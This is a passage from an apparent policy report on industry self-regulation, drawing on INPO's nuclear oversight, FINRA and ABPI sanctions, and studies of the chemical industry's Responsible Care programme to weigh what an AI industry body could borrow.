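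Even the shutdown did not change the executives' minds at first. In September 1987 the chief operating officer told Pate that a consulting firm had traced the trouble to the plant and cleared head office. The next day the consulting firm's president told Pate that the problems started at head office, and that he was sure the company's leaders had heard this weeks earlier. That month the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, gave the executives what his spokesman called the strongest tongue-lashing he had heard from him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO gave the plant another 5. At an exit meeting in October the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised the company.

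Pate then wrote to the board. He called the shift workers' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed head office for it. Operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, he wrote, but nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He asked the company to send copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin forwarded it on 29 January, writing that it raised no new substantive issues. Austin resigned on 3 February, after INPO's criticisms had become public, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The NRC let the plant restart in 1989. The shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

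*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says INPO engineered the dismissal of a plant owner's two top executives by leaking damaging information to the NRC. If this refers to Peach Bottom, it overstates both INPO's secrecy and its power. Pate openly asked the company to hand over the letter, and by then the NRC had kept the plant closed for nine months. INPO did see the decline early and correctly identified who was to blame, but three years of private warnings achieved little. The company's leadership changed only after the NRC's shutdown had cut off the plant's revenue and outsiders had read INPO's assessment of the company.

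### Davis-Besse: damage that the inspections missed

INPO knew that Peach Bottom was in trouble, but at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, damage grew for years without inspectors catching it. In 2002 workers found that boric acid from leaking reactor coolant had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. In one spot, only a thin inner lining held back the pressure.

INPO acknowledged in 2007 that leaks of this kind had caused notable events since the early 1980s, some involving corrosion, but it started visits devoted to them only in 2003. It also concluded that a poor safety culture at Davis-Besse had contributed to the near disaster there. It told every American plant to discuss the case with its managers, periodically assess its own respect for safety, and find the cause of any unexplained abnormal reading. In 2004 it published eight principles of safety culture, and in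 2005 it wrote them into the standards that its inspectors use. INPO maintains that the behaviours behind a strong safety culture have been part of its daily work since 1979, but it added these principles to its inspection standards only after the near disaster.

The NRC missed the damage as well. The record of a 2004 U.S. Senate committee hearing on Davis-Besse includes a report by Congress's auditors that urged the agency to deal with the issues more aggressively. A second supervisor adds less protection if it relies on much of the same data as the first and shares its assumptions about which faults are dangerous.

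Because INPO's grades are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether its inspectors had doubts about Davis-Besse before 2002 that the company dismissed, as at Peach Bottom, or had no doubts at all. That makes it hard to learn more from the case, since INPO needed more power over the company in the first situation and better inspections in the second.

### Plants got safer, but INPO had help

American nuclear plants run far better now than when INPO began. The figures in the table come from two accounts by INPO itself. A scram is an emergency shutdown of the reactor, and each one suggests that something went wrong.

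| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of a typical plant, as a share of what it could produce | 63% | Above 91% | Above 93% |
| Automatic scrams per plant per year | 6 | None at most plants | Record lows for two years, then a rise in late 2023 and early 2024 |
| Workers' collective radiation dose | High | About one-seventh of the 1980s level | Near the lowest ever |

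Workplace accidents also fell to about a seventh of their earlier rate by 2007. The industry now wants to cut the number of serious events caused by equipment, operations, maintenance and engineering to half its 2021 level, but INPO concedes that this is proving difficult.

INPO probably contributed to the improvement, but nobody can tell how much from these numbers. Every American operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience with their reactors. They had a commercial motive too, because a reactor that keeps shutting down loses money. In 2007, INPO wrote that "we at INPO do not take credit for this success", though it took pride in its contribution.

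High output also doesn't prove that a plant is safe. A plant can run for months without an emergency shutdown while acid corrodes its reactor vessel. Changes in the grades don't reliably measure changes in safety either, because INPO raises its standards as the industry improves. In 2007 it reported that the number of plants graded 1 or 2 had stayed roughly constant, even though those grades had become harder to earn.

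### What secrecy buys and what it costs

Peach Bottom gives some support to INPO's argument for confidentiality. Pate and his inspectors told Philadelphia Electric bluntly that its managers would not confront poor work, and they blamed head office. They might have softened this if they had been writing for journalists. But despite the promise of secrecy, the company resisted showing INPO its internal investigation, and gave way only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to know the facts.

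Keeping the grades secret put people outside the industry at a disadvantage. Families near Peach Bottom had no way of finding out that the plant was in INPO's lowest category, and neither did shareholders, who later paid for the shutdown. Without seeing the grades, outsiders also can't check whether INPO is strict and have to take its word for it.

For nuclear power the damage is limited because the NRC publishes its own grades, which place each reactor in one of five categories. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reported that 90 of the 95 operating reactors were in the top category. *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors* (Davies, 2026) listed the other five, which face extra inspections, as Hope Creek, Summer, one reactor at South Texas and two at Watts Bar.

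The NRC's scale puts 95% of reactors in the top category, so it does little to show which of them is best. This is partly because the NRC checks whether plants comply with federal rules, while INPO measures them against a standard of excellence. The two systems complement each other fairly well, because the public learns which plants have fallen short of the regulator's expectations and executives get a private, more demanding opinion. If an industry body copied INPO's secrecy without public grades alongside it, its members would still be candid, but the system would lose most of its accountability.

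### The conditions behind it, and which of them AI has

In August 2010 Ellis and Pate explained INPO to the commission investigating the BP oil spill, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, was interested in a similar body for oil but told reporters that it would have to come on top of strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). Ellis has doubts about copying INPO. He later gave a Stanford talk, CISAC's *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, which was, according to its subtitle, about why the model works and why others cannot replicate it.

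INPO can inspect and grade its members partly because the nuclear industry is small and its plants are alike. At the time of the oil spill, 26 utilities owned all the American reactors, which stood on 66 sites. World Nuclear News noted this as a difference from the oil industry. INPO now has 22 members. Their chief executives can all meet in one room, and an engineer from one plant can understand another within days.

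Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so their leaders could easily meet and compare grades. But having so few companies makes peer review harder. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can inspect a plant using engineers from other companies that have little to gain from the plant's secrets. An AI industry body would have to borrow engineers from the few companies competing with the one under inspection.

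Most nuclear utilities don't compete directly, since a plant in Pennsylvania can't take customers from one in Arizona, though some have competed since states opened their electricity markets. INPO's members still share safety information, but they keep power market data out of the exchange and promise not to use INPO's material for commercial advantage. That promise is easier to keep when the shared knowledge concerns valves and staff training. At an AI company, the details an inspector would need about how a model was trained are often ones a rival would pay for. Instead of borrowing inspectors from its members, an AI body could hire permanent ones and bar them from joining a competitor for some time, but it would lose much of the up-to-date expertise that borrowed peers bring.

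The nuclear industry also agrees on what to count. It settled on common indicators in the mid-1980s and has set five-year targets since 1990. A scram, or emergency reactor shutdown, means the same thing at every plant. AI developers have no equivalent, and two competent inspectors could disagree about whether a model's behaviour in a test was a serious warning or an oddity of the test. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares four ways of governing AI, rates self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest, partly because some technical checks mean little unless a trusted outsider vouches for them. The rating does not cover an association that sets up accredited laboratories or independent auditors, so it supports building something like INPO's inspectorate.

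AI most clearly lacks a regulator. No American company needs a federal licence to train an AI model, and no agency oversees training as closely as the NRC oversees the running of reactors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that writers who draw on nuclear safety to design domestic AI rules are quite optimistic. But they mostly borrow from nuclear law, such as limits on acceptable risk, liability for accidents and the reporting of incidents, all of which depend on a government willing to enforce them. Peer pressure and private grades could still help an AI company that wants to be careful. Peach Bottom's executives faced both for years, and an insurer could read the reports, but it still took a federal order to stop the reactors.

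## What can it do to a member that falls short?

INPO relied mostly on private warnings at Peach Bottom, but some industry bodies have more options. They usually start with a mild step and move to a harsher one if the firm doesn't improve.

| Step | What the body does | What it costs the member |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Tells the firm what is wrong, and nobody else | Very little, if it acts |
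| Remediation plan | Sets repairs and deadlines, then checks them | Money and managers' time |
| Publication | Tells the public about the failure | Customers, investors and good recruits |
| Fine | Demands payment | The sum itself |
| Suspension | Withdraws the benefits of membership for a time | Those benefits, and some reputation |
| Expulsion | Ends the membership | Everything that depended on it |

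Few bodies have all six steps, and a single case can involve several. In November 2026, FINRA fined a brokerage $4.2 million. The firm also agreed to hire an independent consultant and to repair its checks against money laundering and identity theft, which a fine alone would not have fixed. FINRA alleged that the firm had approved more than 120,000 accounts without a good reason to believe it knew who the customers were, according to A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million For Anti-Money Laundering, Identity Theft Prevention* (2026). More than 50 customers had sent a photo of a landscape instead of an identity document. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

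### Why mild steps depend on severe ones

Ayres and Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation*, argue that regulators should combine persuasion with punishment. *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, an earlier paper by Braithwaite, explains why. Most companies obey the law most of the time because it is the law, but some obey only when it is profitable. If a regulator relies entirely on persuasion, those companies will take advantage of it. If it mostly punishes, it loses the goodwill of responsible companies and spends time in court that it could have spent on inspections. Braithwaite therefore wants regulators to begin with persuasion, get tougher with a firm that cheats, and forgive it once it reforms.

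He draws the sanctions as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base because most cases should end there. Warning letters come next, followed by civil penalties, criminal penalties and finally the loss of a licence. Firms respond to persuasion partly because they know harsher sanctions can follow, so a regulator that gives up its severe sanctions also weakens its mild ones.

A severe sanction does little good if nobody believes the regulator will use it. Some agencies' only real power is to suspend or withdraw a licence. Braithwaite gives the example of taking a television station off the air, which is so drastic that an agency can do it only for an extraordinary offence. The station knows this, so the threat has little effect on how well it follows ordinary rules. Intermediate sanctions give the regulator something it can credibly threaten.

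Braithwaite and his colleagues sorted 96 Australian agencies by how they enforced their rules, and found a group that had enormous powers but almost never used them. One was the central bank, which could take over other banks. Braithwaite suggested that such powers might make gentle persuasion work better, but the evidence for this is fairly thin, because his data couldn't show whether these agencies got more compliance than the rest. An agency may leave its powers unused because firms behave well, or because it has become too friendly with them.

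### When complying is the cheaper choice

A firm that cares only about money will comply when:

cost of complying < chance of being caught × what the firm then loses

Suppose complying costs a firm $10 million, and a firm that doesn't comply has a 20% chance of being caught and losing its membership. If membership is worth $30 million to the firm, its expected loss from not complying is 20% of $30 million, or $6 million, which is cheaper than complying. If membership is worth $100 million, the expected loss is $20 million, so complying is cheaper. The two options cost the same if membership is worth $50 million.

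The body could inspect more often instead. If membership were worth $30 million, it would have to catch more than one in three cheats for compliance to pay, but if membership were worth $100 million, slightly more than one in ten would be enough. A body whose membership is worth more can therefore manage with fewer inspectors.

This assumes that the body expels every cheat it catches. If it expels only one in four, the expected loss for the firm with the $100 million membership drops from $20 million to $5 million, and cheating becomes profitable again. Firms can estimate their chance of expulsion from how the body has treated other members.

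A member of a voluntary body can resign rather than pay a fine. It won't pay $40 million to keep a membership worth $30 million, unless it has signed a contract that lets the body collect the fine even if it resigns. The value of membership therefore limits the other sanctions too.

The inequality leaves out conscience and the damage an accident would do to the firm itself. It also assumes that executives judge the odds well, which Peach Bottom's executives seem not to have done.

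### What makes membership valuable

Market access is the strongest benefit membership can bring. A broker that needs FINRA membership to do business would lose practically everything without it. Procurement can have a similar but smaller effect. A private security company that earns half its revenue from governments that require a connection with ICoCA could lose about that much if it lost its membership.

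Insurance works in much the same way for INPO's members, since few companies would want to run a reactor without cover.

A legislature could also protect members from some liability, for example by letting a firm in good standing use its membership as a defence in court, or by limiting the damages it must pay. This would be worth most to firms whose accidents could be extremely expensive. But unlike the other benefits, it would reduce what those firms pay when they hurt people, so the public should want strict inspections in return.

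An industry body can't create most of these benefits by itself. Governments, customers and insurers have to provide them and notice when a firm loses its membership.

### Compulsory membership: FINRA

FINRA made 970 routine, risk-based examinations in 2025, about three for every ten members, and looked into thousands of more specific concerns. It can end a case with a Cautionary Action Letter, which JD Supra's *FINRA's Enforcement Program Enhancements* describes as an informal disciplinary resolution. If the staff are considering formal charges, the firm generally has 30 days to argue against them.

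In a contested case, FINRA's enforcement department files a complaint and a three-person panel hears it. FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions* explains that the chair is a hearing officer employed by FINRA and the other two come from the industry. The panel then issues a written decision. The possible sanctions in FINRA's *8310. Sanctions for Violation of the Rules* include censure, fines, suspension, expulsion and orders to stop a practice. FINRA can also bar individuals from working for any member.

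Published guidelines recommend penalties to panels, with different fines for firms of different sizes. FINRA's *Sanctions Guidelines* recommend harsher penalties for repeat offenders, up to expulsion. FINRA removed a $310,000 ceiling on recommended fines for midsize and large firms in 2022, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra sanctions reform means larger firms could see tougher penalties* (2022). By then it often ignored the ceiling, and it had fined the trading company Robinhood a record $70 million.

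The table shows how often FINRA used its heavier sanctions. The figures for 2020 to 2024 come from FINRA's *Key Statistics* and those for 2025 from its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). The earlier figures include cases that FINRA resolved for stock exchanges, so the last row may not be strictly comparable.

| Year | Firms expelled | Firms suspended | People barred | People suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
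| 2020 | 2 | 2 | 246 | 375 |
| 2021 | 1 | 3 | 269 | 386 |
| 2022 | 7 | 3 | 227 | 328 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 178 | 257 |
| 2024 | 4 | 4 | 182 | 354 |
| 2025 | 1 | 4 | 187 | 235 |

That makes 20 expulsions in six years, or roughly one member in a thousand each year. Firms leave FINRA far more often for other reasons. InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates* reports that 163 left in 2025. Some may have left to avoid trouble, but the total doesn't distinguish them from firms that merged or closed.

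FINRA removes individuals much more readily than firms. It can bar a dishonest broker while the firm stays open for its other customers. A bar can also stop the people behind a bad firm from starting again under a new name. In June 2026, FINRA expelled a New York firm and barred its founders over claims that they had traded excessively in customers' accounts to generate revenue (Perera, 2026, *FINRA Expels NY Firm, Bars Founders Over Churning Scheme*). INPO could not bar the executives it blamed for Peach Bottom.

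FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025 and ordered firms to hand over $3.4 million in improper gains, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. It also ordered $17.1 million in restitution for customers. One $26 million fine against Robinhood made up about a third of the year's fines. Without it, fines would have fallen by 15%, according to a law firm's analysis in Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*.

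The same law firm, Eversheds Sutherland, counted 431 FINRA disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22% from the year before (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Firms may be behaving better, or FINRA may be treating them more leniently. It may also be settling more matters informally, which its statistics on formal actions leave out. FINRA's staff shrank from about 4,200 to 3,700 during the year, which could make it less likely to detect cheating unless better software makes up for the loss.

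Actions against small firms rose despite the decline. Another law firm, CSG Law, counted 103 formal actions against them in 2025, up 27%, while actions against large firms fell by more than 30%. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) quotes a CSG lawyer who used to work for FINRA as saying there could be legitimate reasons for this. FINRA disputes CSG's claim that actions against small firms have risen by more than 90% since 2020, though it accepts that they have risen. There are more than 2,900 small firms and only about 150 large ones, so readers can learn little from the raw count about which group FINRA treats more harshly.

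### Voluntary membership: British drug companies

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) is a voluntary trade association for drug companies. Its members must follow a code on how they promote prescription medicines. The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) runs the code and handles complaints independently of the ABPI, according to Clifford Chance's *ABPI trade association member suspended for two years* (2023).

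In March 2023, the association suspended Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Saxenda, for two years. The company had sponsored a course that trained health professionals to set up weight-loss services, and The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Novo Nordisk suspended from ABPI membership for two years* reports that the course was "clearly linked" to the promotion of Saxenda. Novo Nordisk was suspended even though it had a place on the association's board and one of its senior managers was the association's former president, according to Research Professional News' *Novo Nordisk blocked from pharmaceutical industry group membership for two years*.

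The suspension removed Novo Nordisk from the association's board and all its other groups, and cut off its access to the association's information and briefings. The company could still sell its drugs, but it had to keep following the code, go through two more audits and report on its progress every quarter. The association readmitted it in March 2025, after the audits showed sustained improvement, according to PharmiWeb's *Novo Nordisk ABPI membership restored* (2025). This is close to what Braithwaite recommends, which is a painful sanction followed by forgiveness if the firm reforms.

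It was only the eighth time in 40 years that the association had imposed such a serious sanction. Other voluntary bodies, including INPO and the chemical industry's association, have been just as reluctant to impose one.

FINRA rarely expels firms either, so a body that expels few members isn't necessarily weak. How it treats serious offenders matters more. FINRA punishes hundreds of people and firms every year without expelling them, and a broker has good reason to think that a harsher penalty could follow. INPO gave Peach Bottom its lowest grade twice and still didn't suspend the owner.

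### The expulsion problem

When a voluntary body expels a member, it loses its influence over that firm, which may carry on as before. The body's inspectors can no longer visit, the firm stops reporting its near misses, and the firm's chief executive no longer has to face the other chief executives at meetings.

An accident at an expelled firm would still hurt the remaining members, so the body has the strongest reason to keep its most dangerous member, which is also the one that most deserves to be expelled. A firm that understands this can threaten to resign whenever the body gets strict. The threat is stronger if the firm is large, because the body would lose a big share of its income and could no longer claim to represent the industry.

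The British drug association avoided this problem by suspending Novo Nordisk while keeping it bound by the code. That worked because the company wanted to return. A firm that didn't care about returning could have refused the audits, which is another reason the value of membership matters.

A body can also refer the case to a more powerful authority, as INPO did when it passed its assessments to the NRC. FINRA hardly needs to do this, because a broker it expels generally has to close. A voluntary body without a strong regulator behind it may not have this option.

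Braithwaite also suggests putting pressure on the whole industry. In his second pyramid, government first lets an industry regulate itself, then moves towards direct regulation and automatic punishment if the industry abuses that freedom. This gives members a reason to put pressure on a reckless firm even after it has left the industry body, because its behaviour could bring stricter rules for all of them. The approach is rather unfair to careful firms, which might suffer for something they couldn't prevent.

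### Notice, a hearing and an appeal

A body that can badly damage a firm should have to prove its case, particularly when the firm's competitors help decide it. The firm first needs notice of the rule it may have broken and the evidence against it, with enough time to answer. FINRA now contacts a firm even before sending a Cautionary Action Letter, so that the firm can dispute the conclusion. FINRA must also give a member seven days' written notice before summarily suspending or expelling it for not paying a fine.

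Someone other than the investigators should then hear the case. FINRA's industry panellists know how brokers work, but they could sympathise with the accused firm or see it as a rival. The British drug association divides the job differently. The PMCPA investigates complaints and runs the appeals, and the association's board then decides what happens to the firm's membership.

An appeal should go to people who had no part in the first decision. A firm that loses before a FINRA panel has the same route of appeal as a rejected applicant, and FINRA doesn't enforce the sanction while its National Adjudicatory Council considers the case. Since a 2024 court ruling, fast-track expulsions must also wait for a possible SEC review, according to Bracewell's *FINRA Facts And Trends* (2025).

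Firms also need some protection against a body fining them to raise money. FINRA sets its operating budget as though it will collect no fines, and it doesn't base its employees' pay on them.

Even so, many members consider FINRA's process unfair. Defence lawyers complain in Mondaq's *Report From FINRA Enforcement External Review* that FINRA sometimes demands settlements far above the range in its own guidelines. These lawyers have an interest in saying this because they represent the accused firms, but the outside reviewers FINRA commissioned, Eckert and Paredes (2026), also wanted the guidelines to carry more weight in settlements. Their report, *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program*, makes 24 recommendations. According to National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program*, these include a five-year limit on pursuing some old violations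 and a neutral person to settle disputes over demands for information. Eckert and Paredes relied on dozens of meetings and their own judgement and did not analyse past cases, so their report shows more about what people dislike about the process than about how well it protects investors.

All these protections take time. The investigation of Novo Nordisk started in June 2021, and the suspension came 21 months later. That may be acceptable for a misleading training course, but a dangerous plant could hurt people while its owner appeals. A safety body therefore needs the power to order a temporary stop before the full hearing, which should follow soon afterwards. FINRA already has rules for temporary cease-and-desist orders, and Eckert and Paredes accept that it should be able to skip some of their recommended steps when serious harm is imminent.

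## Does membership make firms safer?

Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The chemical industry offers a better test. Its trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, has run the Responsible Care programme since the late 1980s, but most chemical companies have never joined. Federal law requires plants above a certain size to report the toxic chemicals they release, whether or not their owners are members. Economists have used these reports, along with government records of serious accidents, to compare members with non-members.

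It is hard to tell whether membership makes companies safer by comparing members with non-members, because companies choose whether to join. Members may have more accidents because membership made them careless, or because dangerous companies joined when they needed the programme's good name. They may have fewer because the programme worked, or because careful companies joined knowing they already met its requirements. Researchers have tried several ways of separating the programme's effect from existing differences between companies, and their results depend a good deal on the method.

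Comparing whole industries doesn't solve the problem. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, notes that codes emerged only in industries the public saw as unsafe or untrustworthy. An industry with a code might therefore have a worse record than one without, even if the code helps.

### What the chemical companies promised

Members of the association had to accept ten guiding principles and six codes, which covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, customers' handling of products, and emergency planning with the community. Together the codes contained more than 100 management practices, but they did not specify what results companies had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement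 by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association's stated policy was to remove any company that persistently ignored the programme, but one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied on thousands of meetings a year, where leading companies could identify the laggards and press them to improve.

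Gentle pressure of this kind could still work. Executives don't like to look bad in front of their peers, managers may come to see the safety of the neighbourhood as part of their job, and companies can copy methods that worked elsewhere. But the companies that most need this help may not use it. King and Lenox cite a study of 16 plants in which Responsible Care had the most influence on companies that already had an environmental programme.

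Outsiders had trouble checking whether members kept their promises. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, called 192 member plants with nine questions about safety and environmental policies that the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded and only 17% of those, or about one in ten of the plants called, answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

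### Members polluted more and improved no faster

King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants that belonged to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of these companies were in the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical a plant emitted, because some are far more poisonous than others. The smaller the spill that the law treats as an emergency, the more weight a chemical received, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below their estimate of what a plant of its size, in its branch of the industry, would normally emit that year. Without this step, a large fibre factory would look badly run beside a small producer of industrial gases, however careful its managers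 were.

In 1990 members tended to be dirtier than similar non-members, and they also worked in dirtier branches of the industry. They were bigger and better known too, with name recognition measured partly by a survey of business students. The members' poor records fit adverse selection, but companies with such records also had the most to learn from the programme, so some may have joined in good faith. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join in later years or that clean ones left to avoid being associated with them.

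From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to what was normal for their branch of the industry. The gap was about 0.045 of a standard deviation a year, which is small but unlikely to be chance. King and Lenox then ran a stricter test that compared each company with its own record in other years, which removes any lasting difference between companies that join and companies that don't. Members still seemed to do worse, but this time the gap could have been chance. Only the few companies that joined or left during the period provide evidence about the programme's effect in this test. It is therefore fairly safe to say that Responsible Care didn't speed up its members' progress, but the evidence is too weak to say that it slowed them down.

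The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by only about 2. One possible explanation is that Responsible Care drew the attention of campaigners and officials to non-members. If so, the programme reduced pollution mostly at companies that hadn't joined it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were and reduced their apparent improvement.

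These figures are a reason to read an association's own statistics carefully. The American Chemistry Council's *Protecting the Environment* states that member plants cut their emissions of hazardous air pollutants by 6% between 2017 and 2023. That may be accurate, but it doesn't show that the programme caused the fall. Emissions fell across the industry in the 1990s, and the firms that sped up their reductions were not the members.

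### A better test of pollution

To find plants that had ended up in the programme for reasons unrelated to their own pollution, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used the fact that a company joins with all its plants.

An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the idea with Dow Chemical. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to pay for that cleanup anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, though nothing else there has changed. Economists can use many such cases to estimate how membership affects a plant whose own circumstances didn't cause the company to join. They call the outside influence, here the pressure in New Jersey, an instrumental variable.

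The method fails if engineers at the New Jersey plant discover a cheaper way to cut pollution and Dow then uses it in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical tests for such problems, but the tests can't fully rule them out. The method also doesn't work for companies with only one plant, so for those they relied on other influences, such as whether the company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

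The data covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with a similar plant outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase equalled roughly four years of reductions.

The exact figure should be treated with caution because the size of the harm depends on the sample and the method. In the earlier draft, which used 2,735 plants, most tests showed no average change in pollution relative to a plant's size, and several showed a rise of 7–9% in air pollution. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average. In the draft, membership seemed to help at a small group of plants, but pollution went up at a much larger group. That would make sense if a few companies worked hard to keep the programme credible while the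 rest took advantage of them.

Membership could increase pollution by protecting a company from criticism. A company that feels less pressure from neighbours and campaigners has less reason to spend money on cleaner equipment. King and Lenox raised this possibility, and the later result supports it, although neither study observed what managers were thinking.

### Serious accidents are a different story

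The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion when they looked at accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies, again from 1988 to 2001. It counts accidents that killed at least one person or sent at least three to hospital, because companies had to report these to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency.

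The slide deck *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* gives a rate of 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year for members and 1.12 for non-members. But the plants weren't alike, and the more dangerous ones may have been more likely to belong to members.

To deal with this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used another instrumental variable, based on a federal law that forced plants to install strict controls for certain hazardous air pollutants. A company that emitted a lot of them had to clean up anyway, so it could join Responsible Care at little extra cost and get the good publicity. The required equipment burns or absorbs gases before they leave the plant, but it doesn't stop a worker from falling or pressure from building up in a tank. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran therefore argue that the law affected membership without directly affecting accidents.

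By this method, membership reduced accidents by 69.3%, or 2.99 per 100 plants a year. The reduction was larger, at 85.9%, for fires, explosions, leaks and accidents that involved breaches of safety rules related to the programme's codes. The estimate for fatal accidents alone was too uncertain to show an effect.

The 69.3% reduction is probably an overestimate. It is only just statistically significant at the 10% level, a lenient threshold that a useless programme would meet about one time in ten. It also implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without Responsible Care, nearly four times the rate for non-members. Members' plants may well have been more dangerous than non-members' plants, but that is a very large difference.

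Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also tried a simpler method, matching member plants with non-member plants that had similar recorded characteristics. The estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, equal to a little under a third of members' actual accident rate. Matching can't account for differences that nobody recorded, but both methods suggest that members had fewer accidents than they would have had outside the programme.

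Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that even the smaller effect saved $180 million a year. They assumed property damage of $26 million per accident, which seems high for an event that might involve little more than three injured workers, so the true saving could be much lower.

The benefit doesn't seem to have lasted. When Li and colleagues used a similar method for 1995 to 2010, they found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme may have helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. In 1992, OSHA introduced a rule on preventing chemical accidents. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that by 2002 laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. If non-members had to adopt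 the same practices, workers everywhere gained, but comparing members with non-members would no longer show any advantage from joining.

### Why accidents might fall while pollution doesn't

According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, one programme could make the same plants safer but dirtier because improving safety and reducing pollution differ in what they cost a company and what the company gets back.

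An explosion destroys a company's equipment and can lead to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Preventing one often depends on whether senior managers focus on safety, which costs relatively little. Responsible Care encouraged this focus by requiring chief executives to sign the annual reports and exposing them to pressure from their peers at regional meetings. Workers also had good reason to cooperate, because an explosion would hurt them.

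Cutting pollution is more expensive. A company may have to redesign a production process or buy equipment to treat its waste, and it gets little of the benefit. Some of the chemicals in the federal reports weren't regulated, so a company that released less of them wouldn't save money on fines or compliance.

The industry's shared reputation probably adds to the difference, because explosions attract wide public attention. A slow leak of excess toxic gas may go unnoticed, so the plant's competitors have little reason to complain. King and Lenox observe that a trade association can protect its members by changing public opinion without changing how plants operate. Barnett and King found that after Responsible Care began, an accident at one company did less harm to other companies' share prices. Yet members' pollution improved no faster than non-members' in the same years.

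Peer pressure therefore seems to work best on dangers that also threaten the company itself. When the harm falls mostly on outsiders and takes a long time to appear, members have less to lose by ignoring it, so an industry body needs something stronger than meetings.

### The programme brought in outside auditors

The most obvious weakness of the early programme was that companies assessed themselves. From 1996 a member could ask other companies to review it, but the reviewers didn't measure emissions or look for legal violations.

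The association changed this after critics, including King and Lenox, drew attention to the problem. It responded to their findings by saying it had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In an essay for the Tuck School of Business, King writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped to improve Responsible Care.

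Certification by an outside auditor became compulsory in 2005. Auditors from accredited firms had to visit each company's headquarters and some of its plants. Every member had to complete certification by the end of 2007 and repeat it every three years.

Because the change affected all members at a known date, researchers can estimate its effect by measuring how much members improved after 2005 and subtracting how much non-members improved over the same years. If members' emissions fell by 20% and non-members' by 15%, for example, they would attribute only 5 percentage points to certification. This method, known as difference-in-differences, can account for the fact that members were dirtier to begin with, but it assumes that both groups would have kept improving at the same pace as each other without certification.

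Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, applied it to 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions, and the result held when they changed their assumptions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, did the same for accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. They found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

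Despite these results, the auditors may have achieved something. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement could easily go unnoticed. The 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues also contains hints that members' emissions began to fall faster in 2009 and 2010. Certification might have needed time to work, but a deep recession had just disrupted production and may have affected the two groups differently.

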